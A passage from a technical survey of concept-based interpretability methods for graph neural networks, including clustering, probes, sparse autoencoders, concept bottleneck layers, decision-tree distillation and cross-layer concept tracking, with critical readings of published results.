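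A cluster of this kind describes one place in the graph rather than a role that recurs in many places, as a concept should. Magister and colleagues attribute the difference between k-means and hierarchical clustering to k-means minimising the variance within clusters. This can't be the full explanation, because they ran hierarchical clustering with Ward's method, which chooses each merge to increase that same variance as little as possible.

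The number of clusters probably matters more. With 700 nodes and ten clusters, the average k-means cluster has 70 nodes. A house has only five, so most clusters must span many houses. The other two algorithms can return many small clusters, because Magister and colleagues chose the number of hierarchical clusters from a tree diagram of the merges, and the number of DBSCAN clusters depends on a distance setting. Nodes of one house are good candidates for a small cluster because message passing mixes their vectors and they share an attachment to the base graph.

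The completeness scores suggest that the clusters did not generally group nodes by house. If every cluster of house nodes contained one whole house, the most common role would make up two of its five nodes, and completeness could again reach only about 0.657. In the last message-passing layer, hierarchical clustering scored 0.810 and DBSCAN 0.920. Many of their clusters must therefore have contained mostly nodes with a single role, even if some were too small to be useful as concepts.

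### Matching neurons to formulas

To find the formula that best describes a neuron, Xuanyuan and colleagues first score each basic property on their list, such as "has three neighbours", by how well it matches the nodes where the neuron is active. If $A$ is the set of nodes where the neuron exceeds a threshold, $C$ the set of nodes with the property and $a_i$ the neuron's activation at node $i$, the score is

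$$\frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i \in C} a_i}{\sum_{i} a_i}$$

The score is the product of two factors. The first is the overlap between the set of nodes where the neuron exceeds its threshold and the set of nodes with the property. The second is the share of the neuron's total activation that falls on nodes with the property. Suppose a neuron exceeds its threshold at eight atoms, ten atoms have the property, and six are in both sets. The two sets contain twelve distinct atoms, so the overlap is 6/12. If the ten atoms with the property carry 90 percent of the activation, the score is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Xuanyuan and colleagues average this score over all graphs and choose the threshold that maximizes the average.

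The search then joins properties with "and", "or" and "not". The number of possible formulas grows too fast to test them all, so a beam search extends only the best candidates at each length.

In their MUTAG network, a three-layer GIN, Xuanyuan and colleagues found detectors for NO₂ groups and carbon rings, as well as a neuron that responded to atoms in neither. Another neuron responded to atoms other than fluorine and chlorine that have exactly one carbon neighbour. On IMDB-Binary, a dataset of film collaborations, nearly all active neurons responded to a node's number of neighbours. One fired for nodes with at most seven neighbours and favoured the label "action", while another fired for nodes with at most five and favoured "romance". A search limited to recognisable social patterns would probably have missed such a small difference.

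The label "carbon ring" can be misleading because the formulas describe only atom types, neighbours and numbers of neighbours, none of which specifies a closed ring. Carbon atoms with certain neighbours usually lie on rings in these molecules, so a neuron that responds to those neighbours looks like a ring detector to a person inspecting where it is active.

A good match between a neuron and a concept also doesn't show that the network relies on the neuron. Xuanyuan and colleagues found neurons that matched a concept but contributed little to any prediction, and others that favoured both classes. At least three neurons in the MUTAG network detected NO₂ in slightly different ways. Longer training made neurons harder to describe, even when accuracy had stopped improving.

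### Linear probes

To train a linear probe, a researcher freezes the network and fits a prediction $\hat z_v = w^\top h_v + b$ to the known value $z_v$ of a property at each node. Besides yes-or-no properties, probes can predict quantities, such as the number of neighbours. A common score for these is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_v (z_v - \hat z_v)^2}{\sum_v (z_v - \bar z)^2}$$

where $\bar z$ is the average. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

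Probes are usually linear because a more powerful probe could itself compute the property from other information in the embedding. *Probing Graph Representations* (2023), an early application of probes to graph networks, treats this choice as an open question with arguments on both sides. *Knowledge Probing for Graph Representation Learning* (2024) extends probing beyond single nodes, with separate probes for a node's centrality, for paths and for larger structures.

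In *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024) probed for properties of whole graphs. They built a dataset called Grid-House, in which each random graph has either a house or a three-by-three grid attached (class 0), or both (class 1). A house contains one four-node cycle, or square, a grid contains four, and the random part contains none, so a network could solve the task by checking whether a graph has five squares. The number of squares consistently had the highest $R^2$ of all the properties tested, and Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues conclude that the networks use it.

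Part of this result follows from the labels alone. Suppose that both classes are equally common and that class 0 is half houses and half grids. A probe given only the class would predict 5 squares for class 1 and 2.5 for class 0, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.58. Any network that solves the task will therefore appear to encode the number of squares to some extent. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues report a correlation of 0.992 between a network's accuracy and its best probing score. This could be because the networks count squares, but it would also be expected if the probes were partly recovering the class label. A stronger test would be whether a probe can tell houses from grids within class 0, where both have the same label. Plots of the GIN's embeddings show these two groups separating in a later layer, which is better evidence that the network represents more than the label.

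In a second experiment, they probed a GIN that predicts whether drugs are toxic. The probe predicted the average number of bonds per atom with an $R^2$ of 0.81 just after pooling, and they linked this result to chemical knowledge about toxicity. But a network might encode this number without learning anything about toxicity, because message passing collects information about neighbours whatever the weights are.

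A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, tested this possibility on a graph transformer that designs drug-like molecules. They trained linear probes for eleven chemical properties on its embeddings, then repeated the procedure on a network with the same architecture and random weights. The probes did essentially as well on the untrained network for every property. For drug-likeness, which the trained network had learned to maximise, the scores differed by no more than 0.005. The atom features and the architecture already made the properties available to the probes, so the high scores were no evidence that training had led the network to encode them. The toxicity experiment would need the same comparison before its result could be attributed to the GIN's training.

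### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers first used widely on language models, need neither labelled properties nor concepts that line up with coordinates. They approximate each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$h_v \approx W\alpha_v + b, \qquad \lVert \alpha_v \rVert_0 \le s$$

The columns of $W$ are the directions, usually called features. The vector $\alpha_v$ gives the strength of each feature at node $v$, and at most $s$ of its entries can be nonzero. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sums reproduce the embeddings as closely as possible.

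MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied this method to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. GraphCast is a GNN with 16 message-passing layers and 40,962 nodes, which represent points on the globe. From the 512-coordinate embeddings in layer 8, they learned 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at each node. They then compared these features with a catalogue of tropical cyclones. The best feature had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 would mean that it matched every cyclone node and no others. The best single neuron scored 0.01, so a search over neurons, like Xuanyuan and colleagues', would have found no cyclone concept in this layer.

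Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice over the year, although sea ice is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette stress that this is only a correlation. They also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and seasonal rhythms, because the weather data have them, but they mostly marked fixed regions of the globe and corresponded less to weather patterns than the trained model's features did.

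Some features of the trained GraphCast model picked out differences in the number and length of mesh nodes' connections rather than patterns in the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette call these features spurious. On BA-Shapes, however, researchers want to find features that reflect the number and arrangement of a node's connections. Whether a structural feature is a concept or an artefact thus depends on whether the graph is part of the data or was built by the model's designers.

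To test whether the cyclone feature affects forecasts or only correlates with storms, MacMillan and Ouellette changed its strength in layer 8 by up to 50 percent, left the rest of the embedding unchanged and ran ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida. The storm became stronger when they strengthened the feature and weaker when they weakened it. The forecasts stayed physically plausible except at the largest increase, when the storm grew uncontrollably. Later layers therefore use this direction to compute a storm's strength.

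The results are less stable on molecules. A S and colleagues trained an autoencoder to learn 1,024 features from their network's 256-dimensional embeddings. Individual runs produced separate detectors for different halogens, but only a small subset of the features reappeared when they repeated the training with other random seeds. A feature from a single run may therefore reflect the autoencoder's initialization as much as the network.

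### Clustering subgraphs

In graph classification, a list of node concepts leaves out the pooling step. Clustering the pooled vectors isn't enough to explain that step, because each cluster contains whole graphs, and a person has to work out what those graphs have in common.

In *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning*, Teufel and Friederich (2024) cluster vectors that represent parts of graphs. Their network, MEGAN2, learns an importance weight between 0 and 1 for each node and sums the node embeddings using these weights, so the resulting vector mainly describes the highlighted subgraph. An extra training objective keeps the vector stable when the rest of the graph is removed. HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, then groups the vectors without a preset number of clusters. Because each vector already represents a whole pattern, such as a house-shaped subgraph, the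 clustering cannot mistakenly group the separate nodes of one pattern.

On a dataset in which every graph contains either a house or a five-node ring, the method returned 14 clusters for the two motifs. No cluster mixed houses with rings, and clusters for the same motif differed only in how the motif was attached to the rest of the graph. Letting the algorithm choose the number of clusters thus produced the same redundancy that Magister and colleagues had tried to avoid by keeping $k$ small.

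For mutagenic molecules, Teufel and Friederich found the NO₂ group, fused carbon rings, aromatic amines, azides and epoxides, all of which chemists associate with mutations. For harmless molecules, they found two groups that chemists consider detoxifying. GCExplainer's published examples show only NO₂ and carbon rings. This comparison favours Teufel and Friederich's method, but they took GCExplainer's examples from its original paper and used a larger set of about 6,500 molecules. Their method also gave a contradictory result, identifying one type of group containing chlorine or bromine as a strong concept for both classes.

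*Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026) makes grouping nodes into subgraph and graph concepts part of the network itself. *Generating Graphs for a Reason* (2026) generates a prototype graph for each concept in an existing set, which makes the shared pattern easier to see than in a collection of full molecules.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Assumption | What the user supplies | What it can miss |
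|---|---|---|---|
| K-means on nodes (GCExplainer) | Nodes with the same concept have similar embeddings, and each node has one concept | $k$, $n$ and a name for each cluster | Small differences that matter for the label; overlapping concepts |
| Neuron search | A concept lines up with one coordinate | A list of basic properties | Concepts spread over several coordinates or not expressible with the list |
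| Linear probe | The property varies along one direction | Labels for the property | Everything that nobody thought to label |
| Sparse autoencoder | An embedding is a sum of a few directions | Dictionary size, sparsity and an interpretation of each feature | Concepts that don't correspond to single directions; information held in edge embeddings |
| Subgraph clustering (MEGAN2) | The highlighted part of a graph explains the prediction | A specially trained network and clustering settings | Patterns outside the highlighted part |

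Clustering is the easiest place to start with a new dataset that has no labelled patterns. A probe can then check for a suspected pattern that the clusters do not show. On BA-Community, for example, a linear layer could read roles that 30 clusters failed to separate. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one takes little extra work, and omitting this comparison is hard to justify after the results of A S and colleagues.

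The methods also differ in how easily they can be applied to intermediate layers. Every layer gives each node an embedding, so k-means, neuron searches, probes and sparse autoencoders work at any layer, but MEGAN2 produces its subgraph vectors only after the last one. Probes are the simplest to compare across layers because they predict the same property from each layer's embeddings. K-means clusters each layer separately and numbers the clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 3 in one layer has no particular connection with cluster 3 in the next.

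## How can a network be built so that every layer yields concepts?

Researchers use the clusters and probes described so far to find concepts in a network's embeddings, but the network computes its answers from the embeddings and never uses those concepts. Some designs build concepts into the network by having each layer reduce a node's embedding to a short code or a discrete state that later layers use in their computations.

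### Turning an embedding into a code

Magister and colleagues took the first step in 2022 with a module now known as concept distillation. It sits after the last message-passing layer and applies a scaled softmax to each node's embedding $h_i$:

$$\tilde q_{iu} = \frac{\exp(h_{iu})}{\sum_k \exp(h_{ik})}, \qquad q_{iu} = \frac{\tilde q_{iu}}{\max_k \tilde q_{ik} + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and only prevents division by zero. Every entry of the concept vector $q_i$ lies between 0 and 1. To get the code that identifies the node's concept, the module turns entries of at least 0.5 into 1 and the rest into 0.

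Without $\epsilon$, the two steps simplify to $q_{iu} = \exp(h_{iu} - \max_k h_{ik})$. An entry reaches 0.5 when its coordinate is within $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ of the largest one, so the code records which coordinates are nearly as large as the largest. The embedding (−1.2, 2.3) gives the concept vector (0.03, 1) and the code 01, while (2.2, 1.8) gives (1, 0.67) and the code 11. Magister and colleagues use the same two embeddings as their example but leave out the scaling, which changes the second code to 10. The entries of a plain softmax add up to one, so no two can exceed 0.5. Without scaling, $m$ coordinates would therefore allow only about $m$ concepts, whereas scaling allows $2^m - 1$, one for every code except all zeros.

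The user no longer has to choose the number of concepts. But ten coordinates allow 1,023 codes, more than the 700 nodes of BA-Shapes, so a node can have a code of its own. One code in BA-Shapes belonged to a single node, in a house whose roof was joined to the base graph by a random edge. Magister and colleagues regard such codes as rare concepts that GCExplainer misses. The code may describe that node correctly, but it isn't a pattern that many nodes share. On Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, so many tiny groups appeared that the researchers tried shorter codes and settled on 10 coordinates in networks with 40 hidden units.

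Concept completeness was up to about 12 points higher than GCExplainer's. Part of this advantage comes from the measurement, because the decision tree receives every digit of a code but only the cluster number from GCExplainer, which also has at most 30 clusters. Purity was close to 0 on the synthetic datasets, but Magister and colleagues report the score of the purest concept in each network, so little can be inferred from it about a typical concept.

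### Predicting from concepts and correcting them

The concept vectors go to a Logic Explained Network, a small classifier that learns to use only a few concept coordinates for each class. Its decisions can be written as short logical formulas. On BA-Shapes, for example, a node counts as a middle node if it has the concept "middle node, attaching edge on the near side" or "middle node, attaching edge on the far side". The formulas had fewer than three terms and were right for at least 90 percent of test nodes on the synthetic datasets. For graph classification, the module first averages the concept vectors of all nodes.

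Because the prediction depends only on the concept vectors, a person can change it by editing them. Suppose a misclassified node has the vector (0.21, 0.93) and therefore the code 01, which belongs mostly to grid nodes. The person inspects its neighbourhood and sees that the node lies on a ring. If ring nodes usually have the code 11, the person replaces the vector with (1, 1) and runs the classifier again.

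Such test-time interventions raised accuracy to 100 percent on BA-Shapes and BA-Grid and to more than 98 percent on the other synthetic datasets, except BA-Community, where accuracy improved more slowly. On Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, fewer than ten interventions raised accuracy by up to about ten percentage points. Correcting ten graphs would barely change the accuracy on datasets with thousands of graphs, so each intervention presumably changed a concept in many graphs at once.

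These gains show that the classifier responds to its concepts as intended, but not how accurate the network would be in use, where nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. The edits also come after all message passing, so correcting one node's concepts has no effect on those of its neighbours.

### Passing messages between concepts

The Concept Graph Convolution (CGC) of Magister and Liò produces a concept vector in every layer, whereas concept distillation describes only the last layer. CGC also uses these vectors to weight each node's neighbours.

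A node enters the layer with two vectors: a raw vector $u_i$, which is an ordinary embedding, and a concept vector $q_i$. The layer multiplies both by the same weight matrix and mixes them:

$$h_i = (1-\eta)\, u_i W + \eta\, q_i W$$

It then computes a weight for each neighbour from two sources. One is the GCN's structural weight. The other is an attention weight, which works as in a GAT but compares concept vectors:

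$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\big(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(a^\top [q_i \,\|\, q_j])\big), \qquad w_{ij} = (1-\gamma)\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}} + \gamma\,\alpha_{ij}$$

Here $\|$ joins two vectors end to end, $a$ is a learned vector, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative scores. Finally, the layer adds up the weighted vectors and applies the scaled softmax to return to concept space:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} w_{ij} h_j + b, \qquad q_i^{\text{new}} = \text{scaled softmax}(z_i)$$

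The bias $b$ is the same for all nodes, so it makes some concepts more likely everywhere. The first layer has no concepts as input, so it uses the node features.

Each layer learns its own $\gamma$ and $\eta$, both between 0 and 1. Magister and Liò wanted the network to rely on concepts, so they added penalties proportional to $(\gamma - 0.8)^2$ and $(\eta - 0.8)^2$, which pull both numbers towards 0.8.

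The free-standing house shows why the structural weights are necessary. When every node has the feature 1, attention takes a plain mean. With $W = 1$, $b = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, the GCN's values for the top, bottom and middle nodes change from 0.911, 0.955 and 1.077 to 0.982, 0.991 and 1.015, so the differences shrink to a fifth of their size. At $\gamma = 1$, the differences disappear. Attention to concepts can help only after earlier layers have given the nodes different concepts. Magister and Liò likewise found in preliminary experiments that attention alone did not capture the graph's structure.

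The pure CGC drops the raw vector, which amounts to setting $\eta = 1$, so each layer passes only concept vectors to the next. These vectors carry more information than the code of zeros and ones because the entries of $q_i$ are continuous. For example, two nodes with the concept vectors (1, 0.55) and (1, 0.95) have the same code, but the next layer can still tell them apart.

The results on BA-Shapes suggest that networks use this freedom. The pure CGC classified 98.7 percent of nodes correctly, but a decision tree given only the codes from its last layer reached 84.6 percent. Much of the information that distinguishes the classes was probably in the continuous values, which the codes don't show. The gap was only about two points for the full CGC.

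### Accuracy

Magister and Liò compared both versions with a GCN and a GAT. On the node-classification datasets they also tested relational concept bottleneck models (R-CBMs), which Barbiero, Giannini and colleagues introduced in 2024. An R-CBM first maps each node to concepts, then passes messages between them and predicts the label from the result. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over five runs:

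| Dataset | CGC | Pure CGC | GCN | GAT | R-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 98.9 | 98.7 | 96.9 | 47.1 | 100.0 |
| BA-Community | 69.56 | 82.69 | 70.55 | 65.86 | 92.2 |
| BA-Grid | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 71.3 | 100.0 |
| Tree-Cycles | 97.7 | 97.0 | 84.6 | 50.6 | 100.0 |
| Tree-Grid | 99.4 | 99.2 | 86.0 | 59.4 | 99.9 |
| Grid | 99.2 | 97.9 | 87.6 | 50.0 | – |
| Grid-House | 55.4 | 55.5 | 63.0 | 50.0 | – |
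| STARS | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 33.3 | – |
| House-Colour | 98.4 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 | – |
| Mutagenicity | 77.4 | 77.7 | 75.6 | 76.6 | – |
| Reddit-Binary | 87.6 | 84.8 | 73.0 | 48.1 | – |

Magister and Liò write that the CGC beats the GCN and the GAT on all synthetic datasets, but in their own results the GCN does better on BA-Community, Grid-House and House-Colour. Only the difference on Grid-House is clear, and neither CGC did much better than guessing there.

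The GCN in this comparison has a scaled softmax after each layer, unlike an ordinary GCN. If the next layer receives the softmax output, this baseline is nearly a pure CGC with $\gamma = 0$. The gaps of 10 to 13 points on Tree-Cycles, Tree-Grid and Grid would then measure what attention to concepts adds, not how a network with concepts compares with a normal one.

Results on BA-Community suggest that the loss of accuracy can be large. The ordinary network in the GCExplainer experiments classified at least 95 percent of its nodes correctly, while the GCN with the softmaxes reached 70.55 percent. Missing features can't explain the difference, because the GAT reached 65.86 percent and would have scored only about 21 percent if all nodes had identical features. Training also differed between the two experiments, so the extra softmaxes are only the most likely cause.

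The pure CGC did 13 points better than the full CGC on this dataset, although the full version can compute anything the pure version can with $\eta$ set to 1. Training must therefore have failed to find a better solution that the full CGC could represent.

The R-CBM was the most accurate model on all five node-classification datasets, with a 9.5-point lead over the pure CGC on BA-Community, but Magister and Liò gave it the embeddings from two GCN layers as input. Its explanations are logical sentences about concepts that these layers have already computed, and they don't cover how the layers computed them.

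### How much the layers rely on concepts

In the full CGC, $\gamma$ stayed below 0.4 in most layers on four of the five node-classification datasets. On the fifth, BA-Grid, it reached about 0.6 in the last layer. $\gamma$ generally rose with depth, which fits the calculation for the house, since attention becomes useful only when the nodes' concepts differ. The rise was stronger in graph classification, where $\gamma$ was above 0.5 in the last layer on every dataset.

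In the pure CGC, by contrast, $\gamma$ rose steeply in the early layers on the node-classification datasets and then fell in the last layer, except on Tree-Grid. On the graph-classification datasets it fluctuated. Magister and Liò suggest that the fall could mean a network with fewer layers would do better.

The other number, $\eta$, changed little from layer to layer. It was between about 0.25 and 0.5 on four of the five node-classification datasets, and similar on the graph-classification datasets. It was higher on Grid-House, where the network barely learned the task. Magister and Liò point out that $\eta$ may have risen there only because raising it reduces the penalty.

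The penalty makes the low values more informative. When training has converged, the two influences on $\gamma$ balance:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}}{\partial \gamma} = 2\lambda_a (0.8 - \gamma)$$

Here $\lambda_a$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\gamma$ settles below 0.8, the right-hand side is positive, so a higher $\gamma$ would worsen the predictions on the training data. The same holds for $\eta$. The networks therefore relied on structure and raw vectors because these helped with the task, even though training rewarded them for relying on concepts.

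Neither number is a percentage of influence, because the largest entry of a concept vector is always about 1, while the entries of a raw vector can be any size. If the raw entries are around 10, the raw vector contributes about ten times as much as the concept vector at $\eta = 0.5$. So a value of 0.5 on one dataset and 0.3 on another doesn't show that the first network uses concepts more.

A low $\eta$ also doesn't mean that the network needs the raw vectors. The pure CGC has none, and its accuracy was within three points of the full version's on every dataset except BA-Community, where the pure version was more accurate. Networks given both kinds of vector used both, but the concept vectors alone were nearly always enough.

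Magister and Liò's main concern about their design is that the repeated softmax can lose information and cause vanishing gradients, meaning that the training signal becomes too weak to adjust the early layers. Both problems follow from the formula for $q_{iu}$. A coordinate that is 5 below the largest becomes $e^{-5} \approx 0.007$, so the next layer hardly receives it. The slope of the function at that point is also 0.007, so corrections to that coordinate shrink by the same factor on the way back. Magister and Liò say that they did not find this to be a problem in their experiments. The 99 percent accuracy on Tree-Grid, where the network has seven such layers, supports them, but the results on BA-Community are harder to reconcile with that view.

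### Choosing the concepts before training

The CGC learns its concepts from the task, and a person has to work out afterwards what each code means. In *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2026) define the concepts before training. They list the unfolding trees that colour refinement finds in the data and select those most informative about the class. If $x$ lists how often each tree of height $k$ occurs in a graph, the graph's score for tree $j$ is $x_j / \lVert x \rVert$. They then train layer $k$ of a GIN to match the scores for trees of height $k$, and a sparse linear classifier predicts the label from all the scores.

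Every layer thus has concepts with known definitions, but the scores describe whole graphs, not single nodes. The design did not lower accuracy much. On DHFR, a dataset of molecules that may inhibit an enzyme, the network reached 85.7 percent, compared with 82.6 percent for a plain GIN. On PROTEINS, it was slightly less accurate than the GIN, at 75.3 percent compared with 76.2 percent.

Niu and colleagues matched two of the most important concepts on the DHFR dataset to purine and pteridine rings, which are known active groups of DHFR inhibitors. As with the neurons for carbon rings, these concepts are really patterns of neighbours that occur on such rings in this dataset.

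The network was almost as accurate when Niu and colleagues picked its concepts at random. In a version that also learns which trees occur together, random concepts lowered accuracy on DHFR only from 86.1 to 85.7 percent. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that the chosen concepts are the right ones.

Niu and colleagues also intervened on this network, correcting 12 misclassified molecules by editing their predicted scores, which raised accuracy from 85.7 to 87.3 percent. In the other version, they changed the classifier's weights for the two ring concepts, which affects every molecule. Changing one concept corrected 11 molecules, changing the other corrected 8, and changing both corrected 15 but caused 8 new errors. The joint change therefore corrected fewer molecules than the separate changes' total of 19, although Niu and colleagues say it did better than their sum and conclude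 that the concepts work in synergy.

A readable component can also mislead about how a network makes its predictions. *A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks* (Tremblay, Ricaud and Bianchi, 2026) discusses networks in which one module selects a subgraph as the explanation and another classifies it. The second module can treat the selection as an arbitrary signal for the label, so predictions may be perfect even when the subgraph is unrelated to the real computation. The paper's own network has a single readable layer, in which a number for each node sets the balance between that node's features and the structure of the graph. This layer yields no concepts, and a separate, opaque GNN computes the numbers.

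### Discrete states and decision trees

Continuous values can carry information that the codes don't show. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by giving each node exactly one of about ten states in every layer. *GraphChef* (Müller, Faber and colleagues, 2024) develops the design further. The design follows a model of very simple computers that have access only to their own state and the number of their neighbours in each state.

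Training starts with a GIN whose layers end in a Gumbel-Softmax, a function that selects one state but still lets training adjust the choice. When a node adds up its neighbours' vectors, the sum is simply a count of neighbours in each state. After training, Müller and colleagues record what goes into and comes out of each layer's small neural network and fit a decision tree that predicts the output. The tree can ask three kinds of question:

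- Is the node in state $s$?
- Does it have more than $y$ neighbours in state $s$?
- Does it have more neighbours in state $s$ than in state $t$?

The trees then replace the neural networks. They are the model that makes the predictions, so no hidden values remain.

In the trees for Reddit-Binary, the first layer sorts users into those with at most 3 neighbours, those with 4 to 45, and those with more than 45, which Müller and colleagues call inactive, active and central. The second layer marks inactive users with at least two central neighbours, as well as active or central users with at least one central neighbour and at most two active ones. If a thread has at least 15 marked users, the model predicts a question-and-answer thread. This supports the idea that such threads are star-shaped and adds exact thresholds. The second layer's rules also show which first-layer states they use, which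 clustering does not.

An exact rule can also show that a plausible name for a concept is wrong. On MUTAG, the model discards the atom types at the start. The first layer then puts atoms with fewer than two neighbours in their own state, and these are mostly oxygen because the dataset leaves out hydrogen. Later layers use this state to find atoms bonded mainly to oxygen, such as the nitrogen in NO₂. Someone who saw only which atoms were in the state would probably name it "oxygen", although the model assigns it by the number of neighbours.

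The loss in accuracy varies by dataset. On BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, the decision trees classified at least 99 percent of nodes correctly, about the same as a GIN. On Mutagenicity, the GIN reached 81 percent, the network with discrete states 79 and the trees 75. A decision tree that only counts the atoms of each type reached 71 percent, so the trees lost most of the accuracy the GIN gained from molecular structure, mainly in the step from neural networks to trees.

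Müller and colleagues make the trees easier to read by removing any question whose removal does not lower validation accuracy and leaves training accuracy at least as high as validation accuracy. This reduced the trees for BA-Shapes from 30 questions to 21 and those for Mutagenicity from 375 to 91, though 91 questions are still a lot to read. The method also works poorly when nodes have hundreds or thousands of features, as documents in a citation network do.

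Geng, Zhang and colleagues presented SYMGraph in 2026. As Magister and Liò describe it, the method replaces message passing with discrete hashing of the graph's structure and combines nodes according to their roles. They class it with methods that make the computation more transparent without making the nodes' hidden representations easier to interpret. They did not test it, because it appeared after they had finished their experiments.

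### Fitting formulas to an ordinary network

All these designs require a specially built network, but Pluska, Welke and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks*, start from an ordinary GCN or GIN and fit decision trees to each of its layers. For the first layer, they make a table with a row for each node and columns for the node's own properties and the number of its neighbours with each property. From this table, the tree predicts the embedding the network computes for each node. They then group leaves with similar predictions, and each group becomes a new yes-or-no property that the tree for the next layer can use.

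After $k$ layers, each property is a formula with up to $k$ nested counting statements, like the formulas for the roles in the house. Pluska and colleagues also allow proportions, such as "more than half of the neighbours", because a GCN's weights depend on the number of neighbours.

They tested the method on real molecules and proteins, on random graphs that they labelled with known formulas, and on BAMultiShapes, where the label depends on how many kinds of motif a graph contains. All figures are percentages:

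| Dataset | Accuracy of the GCN | Accuracy of the trees | Trees agree with the GCN | A separate GIN agrees with the GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 92 | 99 | 92 | 92 |
| BZR | 81 | 79 | 80 | 90 |
| PROTEINS | 72 | 73 | 84 | 90 |
| Formula of depth 2 | 88 | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| Formula of depth 3 | 81 | 94 | 83 | 86 |
| BAMultiShapes | 99 | 100 | 99 | 97 |

The trees are often more accurate than the network, but on four of the six datasets they agree with it less than a separately trained GIN does. On some datasets, trees that Pluska and colleagues trained only on the true labels agreed with the GCN almost as often as these trees did (79 percent of the time on BZR and 81 percent on the deeper formula). So the formulas describe the data better than the network. That suits Pluska and colleagues' goal of an interpretable classifier, but it makes the method weak evidence about the concepts in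 a GCN's layers.

The formulas also show that simple rules are enough to classify some datasets. For AIDS, a set of molecules tested against HIV, checking whether a molecule has more than twelve atoms is more than 99 percent accurate. On BAMultiShapes, the trees used counts of nodes with few or many neighbours instead of the motifs. Other formulas were hard to read. The models for BZR and PROTEINS often contained more than ten trees, and on the deeper formula the method found a complicated approximation instead of the simple rule that had produced the labels.

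Combining the layers into one large tree would not make such models easier to read. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) proves that repeating one simple tree over a fixed number of layers can produce a function that no single tree of polynomial size can represent. A rule that goes directly from the input to the label may therefore be too long to read, even when the rule for each layer takes only a few lines.

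## How is a node's concept followed from one layer to the next?

A node's concept can't be followed by reading its label at every layer and noting where the label changes, because labels don't keep their meaning between layers. The numbers of k-means clusters are arbitrary. The code from a Concept Graph Convolution (CGC) also identifies a cluster only within its own layer. Each digit belongs to a fixed coordinate, but every layer has its own weight matrix, so the third coordinate in layer 2 has no fixed relation to the third coordinate in layer 1. Magister and Liò found no conceptual meaning in the positions of the digits.

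Comparing the vectors themselves runs into the same difficulty. In language models, *Representations in Motion* (2026) describes directions that rotate from layer to layer. It compares layers using directions defined the same way at every layer, such as the difference between the average activation when a model follows an instruction to be honest and when it follows an instruction to lie. Linear probes allow the same kind of comparison in a GNN, but both methods need labelled examples. Without labels, the only fixed reference across layers is the set of nodes.

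### Counting nodes

A transition table has a row for each concept at layer $l$ and a column for each concept at layer $l+1$. Each cell holds the number of nodes that have both concepts. Here is an invented case with 100 nodes:

| | P | Q | R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 34 | 36 | 100 |

Two conditional entropies describe the table. With $n_{ij}$ for the count in row $i$ and column $j$, $r_i$ for the row totals, $s_j$ for the column totals and $N$ for the number of nodes, they are

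$$\text{splitting} = H(\text{next} \mid \text{current}) = -\sum_{i,j} \frac{n_{ij}}{N} \log_2 \frac{n_{ij}}{r_i}$$

$$\text{merging} = H(\text{current} \mid \text{next}) = -\sum_{i,j} \frac{n_{ij}}{N} \log_2 \frac{n_{ij}}{s_j}$$

where empty cells count as zero. Splitting is the average uncertainty, in bits, about a node's next concept for someone who knows its current one. A's nodes divide evenly between P and Q, which gives 1 bit. B's divide 36 to 4, which gives 0.47 bits. Weighting these by the sizes of A and B gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.47, or about 0.79 bits.

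Merging is the uncertainty about a node's old concept when its new one is known. P and R add nothing to it, because all of P came from A and all of R from B. Q has 30 nodes from A and 4 from B, an uncertainty of 0.52 bits, and contains 34 percent of all nodes, so merging is about 0.18 bits. Merging is zero exactly when every new concept takes its nodes from a single old one, that is, when the new grouping refines the old. In the invented case, the four nodes that went from B to Q are the only departure from refinement. Colour refinement always has zero merging. From round 1 to round 2 in the free-standing house, for example, the top separates from the two bottom nodes, which gives 0.55 bits of splitting and no merging.

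Group size affects both merging and splitting. If every node had its own code at layer $l+1$, merging would be zero whatever the network had computed, and if all nodes shared one concept, splitting would be zero. Magister and colleagues met the second problem when they measured how consistently nodes with the same concept go to the same subgraph cluster. A network that puts all nodes into one cluster gets a perfect score of 1.0, so they marked such scores as invalid. Shuffling the new labels among the nodes gives a baseline. In the invented example, unrelated labels would give about 0.97 bits of merging, so 0.18 is low.

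If k-means uses the same $k$ at both layers, clusters cannot split without some merging, even if the embeddings only gain distinctions between nodes. For example, if both layers have ten clusters, splitting one without any merging would produce eleven.

Label matching instead pairs each old cluster with a different new one so that as many nodes as possible keep their label. Here, B pairs with R, and A pairs with either P or Q. Either way, 66 nodes keep their label and 34 appear to change concept, although 30 of those belong to a group that only split in two. Matching works better for comparing two k-means runs on the same layer, where one expects roughly the same groups.

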